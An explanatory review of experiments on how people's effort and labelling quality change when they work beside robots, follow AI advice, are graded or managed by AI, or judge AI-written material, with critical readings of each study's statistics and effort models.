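Volunteers on Cell Slider, a website where members of the public looked for cancer in images of tumor samples, over-reported on a much larger scale. Candido dos Reis, Lynn and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the General Public for Large Scale Molecular Pathology Studies in Cancer*, compared the volunteers' answers with a pathologist's on 3,082 samples. The volunteers detected cancer in 99% of the samples that contained it, but correctly cleared only 31% of those that did not. The website had cut every sample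 into twelve pieces, and one false alarm was enough to count the whole sample as cancerous. If the mistakes were independent, a false alarm on about 9% of the pieces would produce the 31% figure. The answer for each piece was already the median of several people's answers, which removes one person's odd mistake but not a bias that most of them share.

The researchers could easily correct this bias once they had the pathologist's answers. When they counted a sample as cancerous only if its cell score was at least ten, the volunteers still caught 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other samples.

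All of the Cell Slider volunteers knew that they were helping cancer research, so there is no comparison group to show whether purpose caused the false alarms. Lawson, Robinson-Vyas and colleagues, who built its successor, blame brief instructions and an interface that showed only a small part of each sample (*Crowdsourcing for translational research*, 2016). In their own tests, volunteers and paid workers performed about equally well. Training with feedback made people more inclined to report cancer, which shows that a bias toward reporting it can come from how people learn the task as well as from why they do it.

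People can also answer differently when they know that an AI system will learn from their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to offers to split $10, where a rejection left both sides with nothing. Participants rejected more of the unfair offers if they believed that their choices would train an AI they would later meet. The same happened in a second experiment, in which only other people would meet the AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers report that people continued to answer differently even after learning that their answers no longer trained an AI.

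However, turning down $2 cost participants less than half a cent on average, because they received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round out of 24. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam on the screen, and people may act more fairly when they feel watched. As in the experiment with discarded labels, the treatment may have changed participants' sense of being observed as well as the purpose of the task.

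A change like this isn't necessarily bad for the AI developer. A chatbot company may prefer the answers people think an AI *should* learn over the ones they would give in private, but it needs to know which kind it has collected.

The quality of labels is hardest to judge when there is no correct answer to compare them with. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared harm ratings from 60 annotators who were prompted to draw on their own lived experience with ratings from 44 who were not. The prompted group gave higher harm ratings, 3.12 on average against 2.78, without spending significantly more time on annotation. They were also less likely to say that an item targeted nobody (9.3% of the time against 15.0%). Toyoda and colleagues could call extra infected cells mistakes because a malaria researcher had established the true counts. There were no true harm ratings to check against, so the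 higher ratings could be a bias, or the prompted annotators could have noticed harm that the others missed.

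## Do people try less hard when a machine works beside them?

People sometimes try less hard beside a machine, but most of the measured effects are small, and doubts about meaning explain only part of them. A machine can remove the motives that other people provide, discourage someone who has to compete with it, or seem so reliable that checking its work looks unnecessary.

### A robot on the assembly line

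In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019) built an assembly line on computer screens at a US university. Three workers took turns copying a colored pattern onto a grid, each responsible for one color. After 12 seconds the grid moved to the next worker. A correct cell was worth 1 cent, and a wrong one cost 1 cent.

In the robot conditions, a software robot replaced one of the three workers. The researchers matched its rates of correct cells, mistakes and gaps to those of the average human. Participants knew about the robot and could see its place in the line. Some groups earned a piece rate, so each worker received the value of their own cells. Others received team pay, splitting the total equally. Each of the four conditions had 48 human participants.

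People produced 8.3 cents less per five-minute period when they worked with the robot (p = 0.024), a fall of 2 to 3% from their normal output of somewhat over 300 cents. They didn't report feeling any worse about the task, so stress or dislike of robots probably wasn't the cause. Corgnet and colleagues think people didn't care about the robot the way they cared about a human coworker.

Their model adds social motives to a worker's interest in money. In simplified form, a worker on team pay maximises

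own share of the pay + a × (human coworkers' shares) − cost of effort

Here a is altruism, the value the worker puts on a cent earned by a coworker compared with a cent of their own. The robot's share counts for nothing. Suppose that each unit of effort e adds one unit of output, that the output is split three ways, and that effort costs e²/2, as in the effort model from the first section. With h human coworkers, the worker maximises

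e/3 + a h e/3 − e²/2

and the best choice is e = (1 + a h)/3. If a is 0.2, effort is 1.4/3, or 0.47, with two human coworkers, and 1.2/3, or 0.40, with one human and one robot. Replacing one person with a robot therefore cuts effort by 14%. A completely selfish worker chooses 1/3 in both cases.

The full model adds two more social motives, social pressure and envy. Social pressure works like extra altruism toward the person next in line, who can see what the worker has done. The model assumes that people may envy a human coworker but not a robot. Under a piece rate, working harder doesn't raise anyone else's pay, so altruism makes no difference, but people who hate to earn less than a human coworker have a reason to keep up.

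Corgnet and colleagues used a short test of how people divide money to find out who was altruistic or envious. The results broadly fit the model:

| Pay | Workers | Change in output with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Team pay | 43 altruistic | −15.8 cents |
| Team pay | 51 others | −6.0 cents (not significant) |
| Piece rate | 41 envious | −18.6 cents |
| Piece rate | 55 others | +0.2 cents (not significant) |

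The evidence on envy is better than the evidence on altruism. Under team pay, the altruists' output fell by about 10 cents more than the others', but the rough 95% margin of error is 28 cents either way. Participants also took the money test after the task, so working with a robot might have affected their answers. The overall drop in output was only slightly larger under team pay (9.6 cents) than under the piece rate (7.5 cents), although the paper stresses team pay.

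The largest effect concerned social pressure. In robot groups on team pay, people in the middle of the line with a human behind them produced 35 cents more than those with the robot behind them. That is about four times the overall robot effect, but it comes from only 68 observations in six sessions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of being observed, because anyone with a human behind them had the robot in front of them.

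Altruism also can't explain why people on team pay worked so hard. In the simplified model, a worker on a piece rate chooses an effort of 1, more than twice the 0.47 above, but in the experiment, team pay lowered output by less than 2 cents. For altruism to raise effort under team pay to the piece-rate level, workers would have to value their coworkers' pay as highly as their own (a = 1), and then a robot would cut their effort by a third. The turns were short, and a flawless worker would have produced only about 368 cents, so there was little room for effort to vary. A less hectic job might show a larger effect.

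The word "robot" may have mattered too. The published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), uses "algorithms" instead. *Prosocial behavior among human workers in robot-augmented production teams* (Gorny, Renner and Schäfer, 2023) points out that such labels are somewhat arbitrary, and that people may expect more from an "AI" or an "algorithm" than from a "computer" or a "robot".

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) also replaced people with machines, this time in teams playing a Nintendo game. Team performance fell even though the AI played better than the humans. But team performance depends on coordination as well as effort, so the drop is weak evidence that people tried less hard.

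### Racing a robot for a prize

A robot can also change what a person stands to gain. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) compares two experiments at Cornell University, each with 60 participants, nearly all students. Kshirsagar and colleagues published the first in 2019. In both, a person worked next to a robotic arm for ten two-minute rounds. The person and the robot each counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of 20 characters, and put a block in the bin that matched the count. The robot's speed varied at random. Before each round, the person learned how many strings the robot was expected to finish, from 5 to 45.

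The person worked for a chance to win a prize of up to $3.90. In the first experiment the robot was a rival:

chance of winning = (own score − robot's score + 50)%

In the second, it helped:

chance of winning = (own score + robot's score)%

One more string added one percentage point in either case. Someone who cared only about money and tiredness would therefore ignore the robot.

People did slightly worse when they competed against a faster robot. Each extra string the robot counted lowered the human score by 0.043. Between the slowest and the fastest robot, that adds up to about 1.7 strings, or 8% of the average score. When the robot helped, each extra string it counted raised the human score by 0.023, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.004).

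Dreyfuss and colleagues explain this by people's dislike of disappointment. Suppose a person has a chance p of winning a prize worth v, and a disappointment hurts λ times as much as an equally large pleasant surprise feels good. The prospect is then worth

p v − (λ − 1) p (1 − p) v

The second term is the expected pain of disappointment, after subtracting the pleasant surprises. It is largest when the chance of winning is 50%, because the outcome is then most uncertain. For example, with a $2 prize and λ = 1.5, a person who scores 20 has a 25% chance of winning against a rival robot that scores 45. Another string is worth about 1.5 cents to that person, because it moves the chance closer to 50%. Against a robot that scores 5, the chance is 65%, and another string is worth about 2.3 cents. Counting only the money, it is worth 2 cents in both cases. If the robot helps instead, the chance is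 65% with the fast robot and 25% with the slow one, so a fast robot encourages effort.

This theory makes the same prediction about a human rival, but neither experiment included one. The results therefore show how people respond to a fast coworker, and that response may not depend on the coworker being a machine. The two experiments also took place eight months apart and offered different rewards for taking part, and participants weren't randomly assigned between them. A comparison between the experiments is therefore less reliable than the results within each one, where the robot's speed varied randomly.

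Fast robots had a clearer effect on people's confidence in their own ability than on their effort. When people competed against the robot, their confidence was about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale with the fastest robot than with the slowest. The difference was about 0.3 points when the robot helped them. Effort barely changed over ten rounds. People who feel incompetent for months might eventually give up or leave, but the experiments were too short to show this.

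### When the robot has already checked

Circuit-board inspection is closer to the work of someone who oversees AI, because the inspector has to find the few faults that a machine has missed. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students in Berlin looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except in a small window that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students looked at and for how long.

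Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 received boards that a robotic arm named Panda had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects and missed 15%, while students who worked after Panda found 3.3 and missed 34%. But the usual signs of effort barely differed. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

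Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed Panda kept up the routine of looking but paid less attention to what they saw. This is a problem for anyone who monitors workers by the time they spend on each item, because that measure would not have detected the lapse.

Another explanation is that the students who followed Panda had no practice at finding unmarked defects and little reason to expect one, because they had seen 240 images without any. Students working alone had been finding them throughout the session. People generally miss rare targets more often, even when they're trying. A fairer comparison would have been a group working alone on boards with almost no defects.

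The statistical evidence is also thin. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues describe, found no loafing. People filled gift bags with cotton balls just as quickly and accurately with a robot as they did alone. They tended to report less effort with the robot, but in that task a careless worker would have produced visibly fewer or worse bags.

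A person and a machine can catch more defects together than the person would alone, even if the person pays less attention. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left its correct marks in place, the robot and the student together found about 98% of them, compared with about 80% for students working alone. Full attention would have raised the joint figure to about 99%. Whether the extra percentage point is worth the effort depends on how much harm a missed defect does, and in AI oversight it could do a lot.

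People also try less hard when they work after a reliable person. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people search images for rare targets, one person after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for less time than first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. When Cymek hid the marks, people in pairs searched for longer than people working alone.

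Cymek also describes an earlier study of people who checked documents for errors. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. Effort may therefore depend mainly on how reliable the previous checker seems, whether that checker is a person or a machine.

### Recruiters with good and bad advice

If trust reduces effort, better machines should make people more careless. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and chose which candidates to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how well each person had done on a math test.

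Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs were. All the recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. The main results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and the first 12 applications, which were practice.

| AI advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | How often they followed the advice |
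|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters given the better of two imperfect AIs made worse decisions because they paid less attention. The accuracy figures hardly support this. Recruiters given 75% accurate advice and those given 85% accurate advice differed in accuracy by one percentage point (p = 0.52). The difference comes close to significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

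The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't show that good advice made anyone less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker AI made people spend ten seconds longer. They may have stopped to think whenever they disagreed with it. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they weren't gathering much more information.

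Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If recruiters followed the AI that was 75% accurate only 53% of the time and still got 75% of decisions right, they must have overruled about 95% of its mistakes and 31% of its correct recommendations. People who were right only 72% of the time on their own seem unlikely to have spotted nearly every mistake. Perhaps the study's measure of following advice isn't simply how often recruiters agreed with the AI.

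Dell'Acqua's theory is easier to defend than the result. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1, and a person can either accept the machine's advice or make an effort, which subtracts 0.2, to find the right answer for certain. Checking is therefore worth 0.8. Accepting advice from a 75% accurate machine is worth 0.75 on average, so the person checks and every decision is right. With an 85% accurate machine, accepting the advice is worth 0.85, so the person doesn't check and 15% of decisions are wrong. The better machine leads to worse decisions, although the person is behaving sensibly.

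However, this only works if checking reliably produces the right answer. The recruiters' own judgment was slightly less accurate than even the weaker AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better to accept everything it recommended. Overruling it lost them about 11 percentage points, so on this task too much interference was a bigger problem than too little effort.

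Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some". Either the wording or the number could have affected how recruiters behaved. Collins expects the result about time to hold up better than the one about accuracy, which seems right because the effect on time is much larger.

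### Which of these is a doubt about meaning?

When people lose social motives, they partly lose meaning in Ariely and colleagues' sense of recognition or purpose. On Corgnet's assembly line, filling in a cell under team pay earned money for two other people, which gave the work a purpose. A human next in line could also see the result, which is a modest kind of recognition. A robot removes some of both. Envy doesn't depend on meaning in this sense, because someone who wants to earn more than a colleague may work hard on a grid while thinking it completely pointless.

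Discouragement isn't a doubt about meaning either. A faster robot lowered people's chance of winning, but counting letters had as much point as it did beside a slower one.

Trust in the machine is harder to classify. In the effort model it lowers p, because a second check matters only if the machine has missed something. A checker who thinks the robot never misses anything may reasonably conclude that her own work has no purpose. But a few visible mistakes could change her belief about the robot's reliability, while they wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the whole product is worthless. The Berlin students don't seem to have concluded that their work had no purpose. They said they felt responsible, and they kept searching nearly the whole board.

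None of these experiments asked people directly how meaningful the work seemed. Gorny and colleagues came closest, in an experiment with real robots at a German university's teaching factory. One person worked at each end of a three-station line that made parts for electric motors. The middle station either used two visible robots or did the same steps with the robots switched off and out of sight. Anyone who completed their own step five times earned a chocolate bar on top of their pay.

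Gorny and colleagues reasoned that people would place less value on what they had earned if robots made their contribution feel less meaningful. They therefore asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell the chocolate they had earned. People who had worked with the robots named lower prices, but the difference was not significant. This test is very indirect, since people can find a job meaningless and still want the chocolate. Nikolova and colleagues measured task meaning directly, but they studied AI that produces the material people review.

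In the same experiment, participants who had worked with robots tended to assign more of the responsibility to themselves and their human partner, which is some reason to doubt that people blame the robot for whatever goes wrong. These participants also treated their partner more generously in a game with real money. Working beside a robot may therefore weaken people's wish to help the team as a whole without making them care less about each other.

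*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly proposes that people hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome after working with an AI than after working with a colleague. In the test, participants imagined approving loans with one or the other and then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. But people who feel responsible afterwards were not necessarily more careful beforehand. The Berlin students felt equally responsible in both groups, yet those who worked after the robot missed more defects.

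### Do language models change this?

People can talk to language models, unlike the machines in most of these experiments, so a language model might arouse some of the social motives that a silent robot doesn't. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble reported more positive emotions when they used a language model. The researchers suggest that it can partly fill the social and motivational role of a human teammate. If so, Corgnet and colleagues' assumption that machines arouse no social motives may be too strong for chatbots. However, people who feel better about a task don't necessarily put more effort into it.

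In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) looked directly for social loafing. Seven groups of four people brainstormed and evaluated ideas in a text chat with help from a language-model chatbot. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to develop their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI doesn't inherently increase loafing. That is a fair warning against assuming the worst, but seven groups are far too few to rule out an effect as small as the one on the assembly line.

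A language model can also do the whole task. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight standard tasks that economists use to measure effort. The models solved most of them accurately and at negligible cost. A participant in an online experiment who handed everything to a chatbot could look like the hardest worker in the sample. Researchers can prevent this by supervising people in a laboratory, but Cymek and colleagues point out that people loaf less when they think someone is evaluating them.

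## Do people try less hard when AI grades their work or produces what they judge?

Some people try less hard when AI grades their work or produces what they judge, but the average effects are small and several experiments found none. An AI grader reduced effort among volunteers who cared less about the cause. Among paid caption writers, an AI grader changed the kind of effort more clearly than the amount. People who judged slogans credited to an AI were slightly less likely to offer a slogan of their own. None of these experiments measured how carefully people compare two chatbot answers.

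### Writing for a machine grader

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, recruited 1,491 Americans from an online research platform who had agreed to volunteer a few minutes for a good cause. Each volunteer watched a 72-second video about hunger and wrote a message asking people to donate to a food bank. Some learned that a group of people would judge how effective the message was, and others that an AI algorithm would. The AI was GPT-4, given the same instructions as the human judges. Some volunteers in each group could also earn a bonus of 1 cent for every point their message scored on a 100-point scale, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. The researchers timed the writing without telling the volunteers.

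Before the task, the volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how much the government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems. Abel and colleagues used these ratings to split the volunteers into a more committed half and a less committed half. The table shows roughly how much AI evaluation changed writing time compared with human evaluation.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | −7 seconds (not significant) | −23 seconds (p between 0.07 and 0.09) |
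| Less committed | −36 seconds | −40 seconds |
| More committed | +22 seconds (not significant) | −10 seconds (not significant) |

Volunteers with a human judge and no bonus wrote for just under five minutes, so the less committed cut their time by 12 to 14%. "Less committed" is relative, since the dividing line was 80 out of 100. The researchers registered this split in advance, so they didn't search for a subgroup that showed the effect. But the case for an effect depends on the split, because the average results for all volunteers are weak.

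The bonus made people write for longer, by 42 seconds when the judges were human, but it did not shrink the gap between human and AI evaluation among less committed people.

Less time doesn't necessarily mean worse work. A separate group of 1,000 people rated the messages, and an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with only about 2 more points out of 100. At that rate, writing for 36 fewer seconds would lower the score by about half a point. But under AI evaluation, the less committed volunteers' messages actually scored 3.5 points lower when there was no bonus. Their messages scored no lower when there was a bonus, although their writing time fell by just as much.

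Chance could explain the mismatch, because a rough 95% interval for the 3.5-point loss runs from almost zero to nearly 7 points. Writing time may also be an incomplete measure of effort, as search time was for the circuit-board inspectors.

Less committed volunteers without a bonus also spent 16% less time on an optional task, writing hashtags for the campaign, if an AI was going to judge their message. A week later, everyone learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and could write one more slogan for no extra pay. Among people without a bonus who learned they had scored below the median, those judged by an AI spent about 13 seconds (20%) less on the slogan than those judged by humans. This result is borderline (p is about 0.10). If it holds up, it would matter to labelers, because an automated score that discourages weaker workers would reduce effort where the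 work most needs improving.

### Longer captions in less time

Labelers are usually paid, and the experiment closest to their situation produced a different pattern. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a street vendor squeezing oranges. People write captions like these to train AI models. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters. The workers knew that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. They received a flat $8, plus $1 for each caption in the top 30% for its photograph.

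Workers with the AI grader wrote more, averaging 251 characters per caption against 229, but took less time, 85 seconds against 94. Whether the AI grader seems to have made people work harder therefore depends on whether effort is measured by output or by time.

Among captions of equal length, those written for the AI grader also scored between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation lower, whether PhD students or a language model did the scoring. This comparison is complicated by the grader's effect on length. If longer captions tend to earn higher marks, the AI-graded workers may have lost quality at a given length but regained some of it by writing more. The 4,160 captions also came from only 208 people, so they are not 4,160 independent observations.

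Text pasting rose from about 10% to 20% with the AI grader. The researchers used pasting as their main sign that a worker had used an outside tool, and some of those workers were probably pasting from a chatbot. But captions written with outside help tended to be better, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality.

Workers may have expected ChatGPT to reward length and polish, and so seen less point in getting the details right. Almog and colleagues rule out the explanation that workers expected an AI to be more lenient. Each caption competed only with captions for the same grader, so a lenient grader would have helped everybody equally.

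ChatGPT graded every caption for $11.67, while three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. An employer could accept a drop in quality of a fifth of a standard deviation and spend the savings on more captions. This only works if the drop is random, because more captions won't correct a fault that most of them share.

Almog and colleagues also mention an earlier study of professional tennis umpires, who judge for a living, as labelers do. The number and type of their mistakes changed after an AI system began to review their calls. No human had reviewed the calls before, so the umpires may have been responding to being checked at all, rather than to being checked by an AI. The malaria experiment also lacks a comparison with human feedback, since all of its workers received their feedback from an AI agent.

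### A manager that paid 40% less

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, found that workers seemed not to mind an AI grader even when it cost them money. They built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 experienced players each spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. Players must first gather materials and make simpler tools, and they can do this in different ways. A manager's avatar watched them work, and after each round the manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

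Some players had another participant as their manager. A second group had an AI manager that followed rules about how quickly players progressed toward the pickaxe, and a third had an AI manager trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos. In a fourth group, a human manager received advice from the rule-based AI.

| Manager | Rated advanced | Average bonus per round | Change in motivation compared with human manager |
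|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29¢ | – |
| Human with AI advice | 31% | 26¢ | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18¢ | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Video-trained AI | 1% | 11¢ | −0.14 (p = 0.03) |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers without a significant loss of motivation or perceived fairness. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction. Players with a human manager thought the evaluation much less fair when it was lower than their own rating of their skill, and this effect was weaker with the rule-based AI. People may see a low rating as disrespect when it comes from a person, but as the output of a rule when it comes from a program. Dong and colleagues worry that employers could use this to exploit workers quietly.

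However, the 40% cut lowered total earnings by only about 4%, because every player also received a flat fee of $7.80. Over three rounds, a player made about $8.34 under the rule-based AI and about $8.67 under a human manager. Players never learned what a human manager would have paid, so from their point of view their pay hadn't been cut. Most had called themselves intermediate, and the AI gave that rating 88% of the time.

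The evidence that the rule-based AI didn't reduce motivation is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its 95% interval runs from −0.20 to +0.05, which includes the −0.14 that Dong and colleagues count as a real loss of motivation under the video-trained AI. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one AI discouraged people and the other didn't.

### Why the two experiments disagree

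The most important difference between the volunteers and the Minecraft players may be what the researchers measured. Abel and colleagues recorded how long people wrote. Dong and colleagues asked players whether they had enjoyed the task, put in a lot of effort, felt pressured and felt they had a choice. The game server recorded what players did, but the motivation result comes from their answers. People can write for half a minute less while feeling just as motivated, or work just as hard while enjoying the task less.

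The Minecraft players also had a manager watching them and played rounds of a fixed ten minutes, so a player who lost interest had less opportunity to show it. The volunteers worked unwatched and could stop whenever they liked.

People may also trust a machine more to judge one task than the other. A program can easily check whether someone has made a pickaxe and how long it took. It's much less obvious that a program can judge whether a plea for a food bank will move anybody. If this matters, feedback workers' reactions should depend on what the AI is checking. For example, they may accept its judgment of whether code runs but resent its judgment of whether a poem is good.

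The players also had a reason to keep going apart from the manager, because they play Minecraft anyway. They resemble the more committed volunteers, whose writing time did not detectably change under AI evaluation either. Someone who labels data only for money is probably more like the less committed half of the volunteers.

Another problem is that the Minecraft experiment changed two things at once, because players with an AI manager also received lower ratings. The AI label might have raised motivation while the low ratings reduced it, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled out. Abel's volunteers wrote their messages before they received any rating, so their results show only how people respond to the prospect of being judged by an AI.

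### An inaccurate grader or a worthless task?

Doubting the grader is different from doubting the task. One labeler may think her comparisons matter a great deal but that the software scoring them can't distinguish good ones from bad. Another may trust the software completely but think nobody needs the labels.

The effort model can keep these doubts apart with one more term. Let r be how closely the worker believes the grades follow quality, from 1 for a perfect grader to 0 for one that grades at random. The best level of effort is then

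e = w k r + v p

A grader that seems inaccurate lowers r, while a task that seems worthless lowers p, the chance that anyone uses the work, or v, how much the worker cares. Suppose w and v are both 1, every item gets a grade (k = 1), and p is 0.5. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effort drops from 1.3 to 0.9. If r stays at 0.8 and p falls to zero, effort drops from 1.3 to 0.8. An employer who sees only the drop can't tell which doubt caused it. But if no pay depends on the grade, w is zero, so doubts about the grader don't change effort, while the same fall in p still lowers it by 0.5.

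Abel and colleagues describe doubt about the AI's ability as the main reason for the fall in effort. Volunteers without a bonus rated the AI 1.1 points below human judges on a ten-point scale for how well the process would identify the best messages. They also thought it less fair and less transparent, but by smaller margins.

Doubt about the grader's effectiveness explains only about a quarter of the effect. Among less committed volunteers without a bonus, AI evaluation reduced writing time by 41 seconds in this analysis, and by 31 seconds after the researchers adjusted for how effective each person thought the grader was. Perceived fairness and transparency, the other two explanations they tested, mattered less. The estimate of a quarter is itself uncertain because the researchers did not randomly vary people's opinions of the grader.

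Other results from the same experiment also suggest that doubt about the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain the effect. The more committed volunteers doubted the AI about as much as the others but kept writing. People with a positive view of technology had more faith in the AI grader, yet without a bonus they reduced their writing time by more than people with a negative view. Among the less committed, the AI's effect was about the same whether or not money depended on the grade (−40 and −36 seconds). Under the model, the effect should be larger with a bonus if people are reacting to the risk that an unreliable grader won't reward their effort with money. But the margin of error on that comparison is almost 50 seconds either way, and the bonus was small.

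An inaccurate grader could also discourage people who aren't paid for good work. The charity planned to choose from the 20 highest-rated messages, so a poor grader might pass over a good message and waste the writer's effort. But this should bother the people who care most about the food bank, and they were the ones who didn't write less.

Abel and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more like a human judge. They told some of the unpaid volunteers, truthfully, that it would score messages on how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable they were. These volunteers were much more likely to say that emotional stories would earn a good score, but they didn't think the AI was any more effective or fair, and they didn't write for longer.

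Part of what remains may be a loss of recognition, which Ariely and colleagues define as something that must come from another person. An AI can grade work with perfect accuracy without anybody reading it. There is a hint of this in the answers of the people who rated the messages. About 30% said they would be less likely to donate to a charity that used AI to pick its messages. When asked why, 40% of this group said that it seemed inauthentic and 19% said that the charity wasn't making an effort, while only 10% doubted that AI could find the best messages. These people were thinking as donors, though, and volunteers may have had other reasons.

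*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) gives a clearer example of how people can find a job less meaningful when a machine oversees it, even if they think the machine is competent. Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to evaluate an imaginary workplace that was about to introduce a new way of monitoring safety. Respondents thought an AI system would protect workers as effectively as human supervisors would, but they rated the job as less meaningful with the AI, by 0.11 standard deviations, and less valuable to society, by 0.10. Keeping human supervisors alongside the AI didn't help. These effects are small and come from a hypothetical scenario, and the AI monitored safety rather than grading anyone's work.

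### Judging slogans credited to an AI

People who compare chatbot answers are judging an AI's work rather than having an AI grade theirs. In a survey experiment with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, Nikolova and colleagues tested whether it matters if a person or an AI wrote the material being judged. Respondents read that many people don't drink enough water, then rated the same three campaign slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half read that AI marketing software had.

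Respondents rated how meaningful the task was on a seven-point scale before and after judging the slogans. The AI label lowered the change in this rating by 0.087 points, or 0.07 standard deviations. The effect is statistically significant only when the two countries are combined. An alternative calculation gives an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with weaker significance.

This effect is very small, even compared with the effect of the task itself. Dutch respondents who believed that a human had written the slogans rated the task 0.47 points lower after doing it than before. The AI label lowered the rating by only about 0.07 points more. If labeling is like rating slogans, the tedium of judging may make the work feel less meaningful to labelers than knowing that a machine wrote the answers does.

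The effect on effort was clearer. At the end, respondents could suggest a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The AI label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points (rough 95% interval 0.7 to 6.1), which means about one in eight of the people who would otherwise have suggested a slogan didn't.

Nearly all of this came from the Dutch sample, where the drop was about 4.5 points, compared with about half a point in the American sample. The difference between the countries could easily be chance (p = 0.25), and Nikolova and colleagues suspect that the American sample was too small to detect a real effect. But the American result is just as compatible with no effect.

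The country results also give little support to the idea that people contributed less *because* the task meant less to them. Meaning fell slightly more in the United States, where contributions barely changed. Respondents may have thought another slogan was unnecessary because software could produce as many as anyone wanted. Such a doubt about the purpose of contributing needn't affect how someone feels about rating slogans.

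People who saw the AI label were less willing to improve the slogans, even though they saw more room for improvement. They rated the same slogans 0.11 standard deviations lower and had much less trust in the author's ability to write good ones.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about preference labeling is its measure of effort. A person who doesn't volunteer a slogan may have rated the other three with great care. In feedback work, volunteering a slogan would be closest to adding an optional comment or suggesting a rewrite, not to choosing between two answers.

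The lower ratings may matter less for preference labels than they seem to, because the Bradley–Terry method uses only the gap between two answers' scores. If a labeler rates both answers lower by the same amount because she knows a machine wrote them, the gap and the label stay the same. The bias would matter if she compared an AI answer with one she knew a person had written, or gave each answer a separate mark out of five.

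In the Brookings summary of the experiment, *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers suggest that small effects could add up for workers who often see AI output. The effects could also fade as workers get used to the AI label. Participants saw three slogans on one occasion, while a labeler may see hundreds of AI answers a week.

### More effort after an AI story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found the opposite difference in effort. They gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed that Brown had written it, and half learned that ChatGPT had. The story broke off before the end, and readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to finish it.

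Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they were willing to pay and work about as much for the ending. They spent about 2% less time reading, which was not a significant difference. Some of the readers then had to copy text for one minute, and those who had seen the AI label copied 19.4% more words (p = 0.019).

Nikolova and colleagues point out that only people willing to do at least a minute of copying reached this stage, so the two groups might have differed in who remained. This probably isn't the full explanation, since the label hardly changed how much work people were willing to do. But performance in one minute of copying depends a lot on typing speed, and people copied to get to read the ending, not to judge the story. The result is reasonable evidence that the AI label didn't put people off working, but poor evidence that AI authorship makes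 anyone a more careful judge.

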